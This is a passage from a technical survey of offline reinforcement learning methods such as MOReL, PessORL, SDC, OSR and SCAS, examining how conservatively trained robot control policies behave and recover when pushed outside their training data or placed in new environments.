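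### The HALT state in MOReL

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, build the incentive to stay inside the data into the environment where the policy trains. Their method fits four neural networks to the log, each of which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Where the predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the method labels that state and action "unknown". The policy then trains on simulated runs inside the learned model, which has one artificial addition:

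$$\hat P_p(\,\cdot\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{HALT, with certainty}&\text{if }(s,a)\text{ is unknown or }s=\text{HALT}\\[2pt]\hat P(\,\cdot\mid s,a)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$\hat P$ is the learned model that predicts the next state. HALT is an absorbing state, so a run that enters it never leaves and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. If $\kappa$ is 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the discounted return from entering HALT is −100.

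Suppose the walking robot can take a familiar route worth 50, or a faster one worth 60 with a 20 per cent chance of leading to an unknown posture, which carries a penalty of 100 in the training model. In that model the faster route is worth $0.8\times60-0.2\times100=28$, so the policy learns to take the familiar one. Unlike a constraint on actions, this penalty directly discourages visits to unfamiliar states and lets the policy depart from the older controller wherever the model is reliable.

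The main theorem concerns how well the policy does in the real environment. Its real return is at least its return in the training model, minus two allowances:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)\;+\;\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the real distribution of starting states and the one the method learned from the log. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. $\alpha$ is the largest such distance between the model's predictions and reality on known states and actions.

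The guarantee weakens when deployment differs from the log. If the robot starts only from states that no logged run started from, $D_{TV}$ is 1 and the first allowance equals the whole range of possible returns, so the bound guarantees nothing. Changed dynamics affect the guarantee through $\alpha$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 gives an allowance of $198R_{\max}$, when the whole range is $200R_{\max}$. These are worst cases, and a real policy may tolerate such changes well.

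In experiments by Kidambi and colleagues, ending training runs at unknown states prevented the policy from exploiting errors in the learned model. Without this safeguard, a Hopper policy had a predicted return of 3,656 but a real return of 2,810. With it, the predicted return was 3,543 and the real return was 3,596, using the largest disagreement found in the data as the threshold. A threshold ten times stricter reduced the real return to 2,082. On 12 D4RL datasets, their method, MOReL, averaged a normalised score of 64, against 55 for CQL.

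HALT is a state that exists only in the training model, and the method adds no action that would let the policy stop. The disagreement check does not run after deployment either, so if the robot reaches an unknown posture, the policy returns torques as usual and the run continues.

The proof depends on this difference between the training model and the real environment. Runs in the two match until the policy reaches something unknown. After that, the training run receives the worst possible reward in the HALT state, while the real run may receive any reward. Since the real reward can't be lower than the HALT reward, the training return is a valid lower bound on the real return, but this bound doesn't restrict what the robot does.

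In practice, Kidambi and colleagues end the simulated run at the unknown step and give that step a large negative reward. The policy therefore learns to avoid leaving the data but gets no training in how to act once outside it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ends simulated runs at unreliable states, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with an absorbing state like MOReL's.

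### PessORL and the value of unfamiliar states

CQL penalises actions at recorded states. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extend the penalty to the states themselves. Their method, PessORL, adds this term to the CQL objective:

$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\phi},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The distribution $d^\phi$ gives most of its weight to states far from the data, so minimising the sum lowers Q-values there. The second part of the sum raises Q-values at recorded states. To find unfamiliar states, PessORL trains several models of the dynamics and measures how much their predictions differ. Among states where the predictions differ equally, it penalises those with higher estimated values more, because those states would mislead the policy most.

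Li, Tang and colleagues prove two results. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the average learned value under $d^\phi$ is lower than the average over the data. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to CQL's own weight $\alpha$, the learned value is at or below the true value in every state, including states absent from the data. The second result gives the guarantee that CQL lacks only if the rewards and dynamics are known exactly everywhere. They acknowledge that without such knowledge nobody can bound the error outside the data. The limit on $\varepsilon$ also involves dividing by each state's density in the data, so if $d^\phi$ includes a state with zero density, no positive $\varepsilon$ satisfies the condition.

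Even a correct lower bound would not by itself improve the robot's actions. In the earlier example with one state variable, subtracting 20 from both Q-values at $s=3$ would leave the gap unchanged, so the policy would still choose the disastrous action A over B. PessORL weights its penalty by the policy's choices, so it would lower A's Q-value more and might eventually bring it below B's. But it would do the same if A were the right action, because the penalty doesn't depend on where either action leads. PessORL also still updates the policy only on recorded states.

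One PessORL test did start the agent outside the data. Li, Tang and colleagues recorded about 1,000 expert runs through a maze, all from one starting point to one goal, then started the trained agents at random points. PessORL earned higher average returns than CQL, BEAR and copying in both mazes tested. This is evidence that shaping the values of unfamiliar states can help an agent that starts in one, but the test used only three random seeds per method and a point moving through a flat maze. The dynamics models' disagreement closely tracked the gaps in the data there, but the researchers warn that it may be imprecise when states have many dimensions. Since CQL was one of the methods PessORL beat, the improvement came from what PessORL adds to conservative training.

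In ordinary runs on simulated robots, PessORL outscored CQL on 15 of 16 datasets, though often by less than the spread between random seeds. On the medium Hopper dataset, PessORL scored 76 and CQL scored 63. Copying the actions in the data did better than both methods on four of the datasets that contain expert runs. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to overly low value estimates.

### Avoiding the edge and acting beyond it

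The argument that pessimism makes a policy cautious requires that training assign a low value to leaving the data, that the policy therefore stay within the data, and that staying there be safe. For methods such as ATAC and MOReL, the evidence for the first two claims is good, at least when the robot starts normally in the environment where the data was recorded. For CQL, the evidence is mixed. Whether staying within the data is safe depends on who recorded it and what they left out.

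Where all of this holds, pessimism removes a major cause of trouble for a robot whose own choices would otherwise take it to the edge of its data. It may also leave some margin against small disturbances. A penalty like PEVI's is five times as large for an action recorded 4 times as for one recorded 100 times, so it favours well-recorded regions, where a slight push may land the robot in another recorded posture.

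None of this guides the policy after a push takes the robot outside its data. In MOReL's training model, every action leads to HALT from an unfamiliar posture where all actions are unknown. The actions' returns can differ by at most one step's reward, so the model gives no long-term reason to prefer bending the knees to lunging forward. A new starting position raises the same problem. Changed dynamics are worse in one respect, since actions that kept the robot inside its data during recording may now take it out.

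The survival instinct does not ensure that a policy pushed outside the data's support will return, because the policy has only the log, which does not show which actions lead back. Every step outside the support counts toward the constraint, so a planner that knew the real dynamics would return as quickly as possible.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can make up for this. In their example, an agent must move along a chain of states to reach the only one that gives a reward, and each state offers three actions. The log contains one action in each of the first two states and one in the last, with nothing in between. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that knows the right actions takes about 46 steps to cross the chain. For any policy learned from this log, there is a version of the chain, with the actions' effects swapped, in which the policy needs at least 10,000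 steps on average.

A real robot usually fares better, because what it learned at recorded postures often applies to nearby ones. The same kind of generalisation probably helped the agent when it started at random points in PessORL's maze, since the right direction often changes little from one point to the next. Pessimism alone does not ensure this generalisation.

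## Simulated robots pushed outside their data, and training them to return

In *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Zhang, Shao and colleagues used a small navigation task to test how conservatively trained policies behave when they start just outside their data. The agent starts on the left of a square map whose two coordinates run from −1 to 1. It chooses a velocity at each step and has to get round an obstacle to reach a goal. The reward is −0.1 per step and 100 for reaching the goal. The training data came from an agent that had learned the task online, and all its runs started at a height $y$ of 0.8 or below. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on this data with CQL, BEAR and their own method, State Deviation Correction (SDC), then started the finished policies at heights between 0.8 and 0.9.

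The new starting points were at most a twentieth of the map's height above the recorded range. CQL and BEAR still failed at the task, while SDC earned far higher returns over five training runs per method. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to CQL and BEAR continuing to follow the behaviour policy. In their sketch, most recorded actions go right, and the behaviour policy tends to go up when the agent runs into the wall. These actions work from the recorded positions, but from a slightly higher start they take the agent further from the data.

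A policy can therefore fail because it stays close to its recorded actions. The test is limited, though, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to expose this weakness and report learning curves rather than numbers. The rule about $y$ also applied only to where runs began, so the log may include a few runs that passed through the strip above 0.8.

They argue that standard benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. A HalfCheetah run starts from a random posture described by 17 numbers, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The usual dataset has a million rows but only 1,000 starting postures. Splitting each of the 17 ranges in half gives 131,072 combinations, so the recorded starts can cover fewer than 1 per cent of them. Almost every test run therefore starts in a slightly new state. CQL still scores reasonably well on many of these tasks, which suggests that a slightly new state often does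 no harm.

### Training on invented unfamiliar states

SDC makes up unfamiliar states during training and penalises the policy if its actions there don't lead back towards the data. Suppose the walking robot's log has a row in which the body leans 5 degrees, the motors apply some torque, and the lean is 4 degrees one step later. SDC first adds a little noise to the recorded state:

$$\hat s=s+\beta\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

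The constant $\beta$ is small, so suppose the original 5-degree lean becomes 5.2 degrees. The current policy picks an action for this new posture, and a dynamics model $M$, trained on the log, predicts the next state, perhaps 4.6 degrees. A second network, the state-transition model $U$, takes only the original posture as input, without an action, and predicts that the recorded behaviour would have led to about 4 degrees. SDC then adjusts the policy to shrink the gap between 4.6 and 4.

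Both models output distributions, so SDC compares samples, four from each model, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). BEAR uses the same distance on actions. Here it applies to next states:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\operatorname{mean}\,k(x,x')-2\operatorname{mean}\,k(x,y)+\operatorname{mean}\,k(y,y')$$

The $x$ are samples from $M$, the $y$ are samples from $U$, and $k$ is a similarity score that is high for states close together. If the two sets of samples are alike, the similarity between the sets is as high as the similarity within them, and the three terms roughly cancel. The policy then has to solve

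$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\text{MMD}\big(M(\cdot\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s)),\,U(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]\le\eta$$

with the threshold $\eta$ at 0.05. The Q-values still come from CQL. SDC is thus conservative training with an extra lesson about what to do just outside the data. It also never simulates long runs, as MOReL does. It predicts a single step, where Zhang and colleagues expect the dynamics model to be accurate.

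SDC's performance depends heavily on the amount of noise, $\beta$. On the navigation map, SDC failed when $\beta$ was too small, because the policy had no practice at unfamiliar positions. Performance also dropped when $\beta$ was large, because the target was too far from anything the agent could reach from the noisy position. SDC also failed when the threshold $\eta$ was loose.

On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues ran each trained policy for 100,000 steps, without pushing the robot, and plotted the states it visited. CQL and BEAR covered only part of the region in the dataset and also reached states outside it, while SDC's states diverged only slightly from the data. SDC's scores were also higher, though unevenly. On a half-medium, half-expert HalfCheetah dataset, SDC scored 101.3 and CQL scored 62.4. On the medium Hopper dataset, SDC scored 91.3 and CQL scored 58.0.

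They also mixed expert and random data in different proportions to test the methods when good examples are scarce. SDC beat CQL on 13 of the 15 mixtures. On HalfCheetah with 90 per cent random data, SDC scored 70.2 and CQL 34.7, but on Walker2d with 60 per cent random data, CQL scored 81.5 and SDC 65.9. Staying near the data is a doubtful aim when most of it is random, and these results don't show that SDC solves that problem.

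### Working backwards from the next state

Predicting every joint angle and speed of a complicated robot is hard. Jiang, Yao and Tan, in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), avoid the forward prediction. Their method, Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR), uses an inverse dynamics model, which takes two consecutive states and estimates the action that linked them:

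$$I(a\mid s,s')=\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,\pi_\beta)}$$

This is Bayes' theorem. An action is a likely explanation for the move from $s$ to $s'$ if the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ often chose it in $s$ and if it tends to lead to $s'$. OSR trains a network on the log to map pairs of states to actions, without computing any of these terms.

OSR adds noise to the first state, as SDC does, and leaves the second as recorded. For the walking robot, the inverse model estimates which torque would take it from 5.2 degrees to 4. An added term in the policy's training objective then pulls the policy towards that torque:

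$$\mathcal L_{\text{SR}}=\mathbb E_{(\tilde s,s')}\Big[D_{KL}\big(I(\cdot\mid\tilde s,s')\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde s$ is either a recorded state or its noisy copy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is large when the policy assigns low probability to actions that are likely under the inverse model. CQL again supplies the Q-values.

Jiang and colleagues prove that minimising this divergence has the same solution as matching next states, where the policy starts from the noisy posture and should reach the same distribution of states that the behaviour policy reached from the original posture. In that sense OSR does the same thing as SDC, but with a different distance measure and no forward model.

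The proof assumes that the behaviour policy's transitions change smoothly from one state to the next, that every state can follow every other with nonzero probability, and that the learned policy gives every action a nonzero probability. A walking robot violates the second assumption, because no single torque takes it from lying on its back to standing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumption may also fail in practice.

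The noisy row combines leans of 5.2 and 4 degrees with the torque recorded at 5 degrees, because nobody measured the torque that would have worked from 5.2. To some extent, OSR therefore teaches the policy to repeat the recorded action at nearby postures. The resulting error is tiny when the noise is tiny but becomes serious as the noise increases.

This may be why OSR tolerates so little training noise. With the same weight on the recovery term, Hopper scored 112.9 when $\beta$ was 0.001 and 17.1 when it was 0.01, compared with 111.0 for plain CQL on that dataset. A $\beta$ of 0.01 was less harmful to HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but at 0.1 their scores also fell sharply, to 33.6 and 16.8. Designers therefore can't prepare the policy for bigger departures just by increasing the noise.

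An ablation, in which Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, supports this. On the medium-expert HalfCheetah data, CQL alone scored 62.4, and adding ordinary imitation raised the score to 85.7. OSR without noise scored 92.3, and the full method scored 94.7. Most of the gain in normal runs therefore came from the imitation-like term, and only a little came from practice at noisy postures. The ablation used only normal runs, so it doesn't show which part matters after a disturbance.

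A variant called OSR-v teaches recovery through the Q-values. At noisy states, it raises the value of the inverse model's action and lowers the value of the action the policy would choose. On data without added noise, this is equivalent to the CQL penalty.

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same objective under another name, C-CQL. They charge SDC with being too conservative, because going straight back to recorded states may not be the best move and because SDC ignores the reward available in the unfamiliar state. C-CQL, they argue, approximately minimises

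$$D\big(M(\cdot\mid\hat s,\pi),\,U(\cdot\mid s)\big)-R^\pi(\hat s)$$

where $R^\pi(\hat s)$ is the expected reward of the next step and $D$ is the Earth Mover's distance, the cost of reshaping one distribution into the other. The charge is reasonable if the aim is a high score, since an unrecorded state may be a perfectly good one. For caution, the extra term could make matters worse. If the reward is mostly forward speed, the term favours pressing on from a posture in which the robot ought to steady itself.

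C-CQL adds little independent evidence. For nine datasets, including all the medium and medium-replay ones, its scores and spreads are identical to those printed for OSR-v, so they probably come from the same runs.

### Random actions in the middle of a run

In the most direct test of pushes, Jiang and colleagues interrupted trained policies with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions to imitate an outside force. All the policies had trained on medium-expert data. The table shows normalised scores averaged over four random seeds.

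| Robot | Random steps | CQL | SDC | OSR | OSR-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | none | 62.4 | 101.3 | 94.7 | 99.1 |
| | 5 | 56.2 | 100.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 |
| | 10 | 52.9 | 99.8 | 92.7 | 98.4 |
| | 20 | 42.1 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d | none | 98.7 | 105.3 | 114.3 | 112.9 |
| | 5 | 81.1 | 102.7 | 113.3 | 110.3 |
| | 10 | 77.4 | 102.2 | 113.2 | 110.9 |
| | 20 | 52.0 | 95.6 | 110.1 | 106.7 |
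| Hopper | none | 111.0 | 112.9 | 113.1 | 113.2 |
| | 5 | 110.4 | 112.0 | 111.4 | 112.5 |
| | 10 | 97.3 | 110.8 | 109.2 | 112.2 |
| | 20 | 54.4 | 89.2 | 106.1 | 105.6 |

With the largest disturbance, CQL lost about a third of its score on HalfCheetah and about half on the other two robots, while OSR lost between 3 and 6 per cent. CQL's losses are far too big to come from the random steps alone. On HalfCheetah, its score fell by a quarter when the number of random steps rose from 5 to 20, a difference of only 15 steps in a run of 1,000. CQL must have kept performing badly after the disturbance ended, as one would expect of a policy that can't return to familiar states.

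However, five random steps barely reduced CQL's performance on Hopper. A conservatively trained policy seems to have some tolerance for small disturbances, but that tolerance ends somewhere between 5 and 20 steps.

Jiang and colleagues report that CQL's score dropped by 47.3 per cent under the smallest Walker2d disturbance, but a fall from 98.7 to 81.1 is only 17.8 per cent. The 47.3 per cent figure is correct for the largest disturbance, so this looks like a copying error.

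The undisturbed scores for CQL and SDC also match those in the SDC paper exactly. Jiang and colleagues say they took some comparison scores from earlier papers, and these are probably among them. If so, the percentage losses compare one group's undisturbed policies with another group's disturbed ones. The trend from 5 to 20 steps doesn't have this problem, and it is much steeper for CQL than for OSR on every robot. The results table does not report the spread between seeds.

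It's also unclear what the disturbance was. Jiang and colleagues describe the random actions as Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.001. Adding so little to the policy's own torques could hardly knock a robot off balance. More likely the noise replaced the torques, so the motors produced almost no torque for up to 20 steps, or the figure may be a misprint. In any of these cases, the disturbance acts through the motors, unlike a real shove to the body.

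Jiang and colleagues also compared OSR with RORL, a method that trains for robustness to noisy states. RORL started higher than OSR on HalfCheetah, at 107.8, but fell to 55.6 after 20 random steps. When the researchers instead corrupted the state the policy received, versions of OSR and RORL with ten Q-functions each scored about the same. Training with larger noise improved both by about 12 or 13 per cent, more than the difference between the two methods. Coping with corrupted state readings and recovering from random steps are evidently different skills.

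### Starting in difficult postures

Random actions produce postures by chance, so Jiang and colleagues also generated difficult ones deliberately. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. They trained the generator to produce realistic postures in which the behaviour policy's choice of action was as uncertain as possible. They then started the robots in these postures and counted how often each policy recovered.

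OSR recovered in 69.9 per cent of HalfCheetah starts, compared with 33.8 per cent for CQL. The rates were 88.8 and 39.1 per cent for Hopper, and 32.4 and 12.6 per cent for Walker2d. OSR's average scores on the three tasks, in that order, were 40, 72 and 43, far below the 100 or so it scores from normal starts.

These results seem more informative than the random-action test, because the difficult states didn't come from the kind of noise that OSR trains on. They are good evidence that the recovery training generalises to some extent, though two-legged walking failed in two starts out of three. CQL recovered in about a third of the HalfCheetah and Hopper starts without any recovery training, which must be due to ordinary generalisation by the network.

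Neither SDC nor OSR helps much after 100 random steps. Jiang and colleagues show a Walker2d robot failing to recover from a disturbance of this length. They write that neither method can bring an agent back from a state quite far from the dataset, because the data lacks the information needed to infer a way back.

### Returning to good states

SDC and OSR treat the recorded next state as the right destination, whatever it is worth. In SCAS, Mao and colleagues instead weight each recorded next state by its estimated value $V(s')$. The desired distribution of next states is

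$$N^*(s'\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,e^{\alpha V(s')}\,N(s'\mid s)$$

where $N(s'\mid s)$ is the distribution in the log and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A next state that never followed $s$ in the log keeps probability zero, however valuable it might be. Among those that did, a larger $\alpha$ shifts the weight towards the better ones, and with $\alpha$ at zero all recorded next states count as they do in the log.

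To train the policy, SCAS minimises the divergence between $N^*$ and the next states that the policy reaches from a noisy state. With a dynamics model that predicts a single next state, this becomes a weighted squared error:

$$\mathbb E\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\big\lVert M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The exact $Z(s)$ is hard to estimate, so Mao and colleagues use $e^{\alpha V(s)}$ instead. A next state then gets more weight if it has a higher value than the current one.

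Suppose that after a 5-degree lean, the robot's log contains a 4-degree lean and a 6-degree lean equally often. The 4-degree lean is worth 0.2 more than the present state, and the 6-degree lean 0.2 less. With $\alpha=5$, the value that Mao and colleagues use, their weights are about 2.7 and 0.37. If the robot can reach any lean in between, the weighted squared error is smallest at about 4.2 degrees. With equal weights it would be smallest at 5 degrees, so the policy would keep the robot at its present lean.

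Minimising a squared error also has a weakness: it tends to produce averages, and the average of two good recorded states may be neither good nor in the data. If the log shows the robot passing a post on the left in some runs and on the right in others, the average path hits the post.

SCAS needs no CQL term. Mao and colleagues prove that, at recorded states, the policy that best satisfies its objective uses only recorded actions. If each action has one certain outcome, that policy is

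$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto e^{\alpha V(M(s,a))}\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$$

In experiments, SCAS's Q-values stayed close to its true returns, while those of SDC and OSR without their CQL terms diverged early in training. So teaching a policy to return to recorded states can also keep it to recorded actions, at least when done as in SCAS. But CQL's results on the navigation map show that keeping a policy to recorded actions doesn't by itself teach it to return to recorded states.

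Mao and colleagues also added the SCAS term to CQL. The total score over nine datasets rose from 678 to 756, and the score on medium Hopper data rose from 53.0 to 96.1. Some scores fell slightly, including the one for Walker2d on medium-expert data. Even without disturbances, the extra term seems to supply something CQL lacks. But the term also steers the policy toward valuable states, which may explain as much of the gain as any recovery does.

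### Disturbance and maze tests of SCAS

In the state plots described earlier, CQL and TD3+BC strayed into regions of very low value, while SCAS stayed almost entirely within the recorded region. SCAS also largely avoided a low-value area inside the data, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the value weighting. SDC and OSR have no means of avoiding such areas.

The disturbance test added Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.5 to the policy's actions for a varying number of steps per run. That is 500 times the magnitude printed in the OSR paper. SCAS scored above TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance and lost less of its score. The results appear only as curves averaged over five seeds, and the comparison did not include OSR.

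The maze test is easier to interpret. It uses an open rectangle, 3 units by 5, with a goal at the point (2, 3). Mao and colleagues removed from the training data every step that touched a corner region of 1.5 by 2.5 units, a quarter of the map, and then started the trained agents inside that region. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to leave it, while IQL, which has no recovery training, took 37.7. SCAS scored 572 and IQL scored 335, though IQL's score varied a great deal between seeds.

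SCAS can hardly have learned this from noisy states alone. Its training noise is 0.003, and on nearly all datasets Mao and colleagues first rescale the state variables to a standard spread. Noise that small produces positions very close to recorded ones, so the policy had no practice in the middle of the removed corner and must have extended what it learned at the border. The layout helps, because the goal lies up and to the right of every point in the removed corner. IQL also got out, but more slowly. In a maze with walls, or for a robot whose correct response depends on which foot is on the ground, the action that works at the border could be wrong further in.

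Further tests by Mao and colleagues on four larger mazes fit this reading. SCAS did somewhat worse with no noise than with noise of 0.001 or 0.01, and its performance dropped sharply with noise of 1. It also performed poorly when the value weighting $\alpha$ was zero, and did worse with $\alpha$ at 10 than at 5.

### When another group ran OSR

Mao and colleagues reran OSR with its official code, tuning it for each dataset as the original paper prescribes, and got much lower scores on several datasets. The first three rows below show the datasets used in the random-action test.

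| Dataset | OSR, own paper | OSR, rerun | CQL, OSR paper | CQL, SCAS paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 94.7 | 63.7 | 62.4 | 75.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 114.3 | 108.1 | 98.7 | 107.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 113.1 | 78.9 | 111.0 | 105.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 96.7 | 42.1 | 48.6 | 88.7 |

On the last dataset, OSR scores twice as high as CQL in its own paper but less than half as high in the other paper. Over 12 locomotion datasets, OSR's total in the rerun was 607, below CQL's 709. Some of the rerun scores varied by 12 to 16 points between seeds, so OSR may be unstable in training as well as sensitive to its settings.

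This weakens the random-action results considerably. Even after 20 random steps, each of OSR's reported scores is higher than the score Mao and colleagues got from OSR on the same dataset with no disturbance. Their rerun doesn't refute the claim that OSR recovers better than CQL, because it included no disturbances. But the size of the advantage in the original table is hard to trust until someone outside the original group repeats the random-action test.

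The rerun also has weaknesses. Mao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and Xiangyang Ji is an author of both the SDC and SCAS papers. Differences between versions of the code and datasets probably matter too, since even CQL's score on the medium-replay Hopper data differs by 40 points between the papers. When Mao and colleagues reimplemented SDC, its score fell from 91.3 to 64.7 on the medium Hopper data and rose from 48.2 to 94.8 on the medium-replay data.

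The qualitative result is sturdier. Two groups, with different methods and different disturbances, found that CQL lost more than policies trained to return.

### Conditions for getting back

Recovery training uses states very close to the data, typically made by adding noise of 0.001 to 0.01. Larger values can ruin the policy. The noise is also artificial because it changes each joint angle and speed independently, while a shove tilts the whole body and changes many readings together. Some noisy states may be postures that no robot could take, and some states that a shove would cause may never appear in training. The policies still recovered from disturbances much larger than their training noise, which is encouraging, but the training objective doesn't explain how far this ability extends.

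Returning to the data also has to be possible, and all three methods train the policy to do it in a single step. The target is always the state that followed the original recorded one. But a person who trips often takes two or three hurried steps, quite unlike normal walking, before recovering. If the log contains no such steps, the training has no target for the first of them. The extreme case is Kidambi and colleagues' chain of states, where the log has no data about the middle.

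SDC and SCAS depend on their dynamics models being accurate at noisy states, where the models have no data either. Suppose the log covers only level floors, and a shove leaves one of the robot's feet over the edge of a kerb. The model may predict that pushing off with that foot will straighten the body, even though the foot has nothing to push against. In that case, the policy will have learned a confident correction that doesn't work. OSR uses an inverse model instead of a forward model, but it is trained on the same level-floor data and would output much the same torque.

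A robot that returns to a state in its training data may still be unsafe, because the data can include moments just before a fall. Jiang and colleagues seem to equate the two when they write "in-sample(safe) states". SCAS handles this problem better, provided that the reward gives a low value to states just before a fall.

None of the objectives penalizes harm done while the robot returns to recorded states, either. The robot can satisfy them by twisting violently into a recorded posture, but it is penalized for lowering itself to the ground in a controlled way unless the data includes such a descent.

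## How learned policies generalise to missing regions and new environments

A policy can also encounter unfamiliar states without being pushed. The walking robot may have to cross a room that is missing from its data, or climb stairs slightly higher than any in the data. Researchers test this by leaving part of an environment out of the data, or by running the policy in a new environment of the same kind.

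### Errors at recorded states and errors in use

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, examined whether an offline method's performance is limited by inaccurate Q-values, by a policy that makes poor use of accurate Q-values, or by a policy that acts well in recorded states but badly in the states it encounters when deployed.

One study separated value errors from policy errors by using methods such as IQL, which can train the Q-function first and the policy afterwards, and varying the amount of data for each stage independently. If the score rises with more policy data but hardly changes with more value data, the policy is the weak point. Over 15,488 training runs on eight tasks, how the Q-values were turned into a policy often mattered more than how they were learned. On one simulated walking task, a policy that imitated recorded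 actions, with more weight on the better ones, scored 99, while a policy that used the Q-values more directly, with a rule like TD3+BC's, scored 191.

For errors in use, Park and colleagues measured how far the policy's actions were from those of an expert policy $\pi^*$:

$$\text{error}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

They computed this average over three sets of states $\rho$: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy visited when it ran. They then continued training offline IQL policies online in six tasks and tracked all three errors. In many tasks, the error at visited states fell while the other two stayed flat. The error at visited states was also the best predictor of the score.

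Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already do about as well as they can at recorded states, and that behaviour at new states often determines the score. They add that very few methods explicitly control that behaviour, which is consistent with the theory of conservative training.

The measurement is imperfect because a policy can differ from the expert without doing worse when several actions in a state are equally good. The policy also visits different states as it improves, so part of the fall in error may come from reaching easier states. The study did not include CQL in these tests.

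One remedy is to collect broader data. Park and colleagues added noise to an expert's actions during recording, which made the data worse on average but spread it over more states, and scores generally rose. Noise takes the expert off its usual route, so the data probably also includes examples of getting back, which are missing when every recorded run goes smoothly.

The other remedies act while the policy runs. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) shifts each action in the direction that raises its Q-value:

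$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Test-time training instead keeps updating the policy itself to raise the Q-values at the states it visits, with a penalty for moving far from the original policy. Both methods scored higher than plain IQL on many of the eight tasks tested, so Q-values must often be useful outside the data.

Neither remedy is cautious in itself. The Q-function stays frozen, so bad outcomes never correct it. If it wrongly assigns a high value to a strong torque in an unfamiliar posture, OPEX increases the torque further.

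### New levels of the same game

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies in whole environments absent from the training data. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. Each policy learned from a million recorded steps in 200 levels of a game and then played 100 new levels. They compared BCQ, CQL, IQL, plain copying, two methods that treat runs as sequences, and PPO, a standard online method that had also produced the recordings.

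With expert recordings, copying did better than every other offline method on both the training levels and the new ones, but all the offline methods did worse than PPO. Mediratta and colleagues then mixed in recordings from a half-trained player, which lowered the average return in the data to about three quarters of the expert's. Copying still did best on new levels, although offline reinforcement learning is expected to do better than copying when the data contains mistakes.

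Offline reinforcement learning does have an advantage over copying when the environment stays the same. When trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, the offline methods matched or beat copying in most games. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline reinforcement learning can do much better than copying when rewards are sparse or the data is noisy.

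Conservative training therefore gave no special protection on new levels, but the results don't show that it made generalisation worse. With mixed data, performance fell by a similar amount from training levels to new levels for all methods. Copying did better on new levels largely because it had learned the training levels better.

The variety of the data affected performance on new levels more than its size did. When Mediratta and colleagues spread a million steps of data over more levels, up to 100,000, scores on new levels rose substantially. Increasing the data from one million to ten million steps in the same 200 levels raised scores only slightly and left the gap between scores on training levels and new levels about the same.

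### Uneven pessimism

Pessimism could still interfere with generalisation if it lowers values unevenly. Suppose the walking robot's log contains hundreds of stumbles to the left and only a few to the right. A conservative method will then penalise some rightward recovery steps more heavily than their mirror images, though the robot is symmetrical and both work equally well.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that differences in pessimism between states matter more than the total amount of pessimism. They tested this on a simulated two-joint arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. A network learned deliberately pessimistic Q-values for four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and then had to control the arm from other positions. The pessimism was equal at all four positions in one version and varied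 between them in the other. The best possible return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate of a Q-value | Even pessimism, new positions | Uneven pessimism, new positions | Uneven pessimism, training positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Uniform pessimism did no harm, even when it was ten times the best return. Uneven pessimism made the policy worse at new positions, including at levels where the policy still performed perfectly at the training positions. The last row is less clear evidence about generalisation because the policy had also begun to fail at the training positions.

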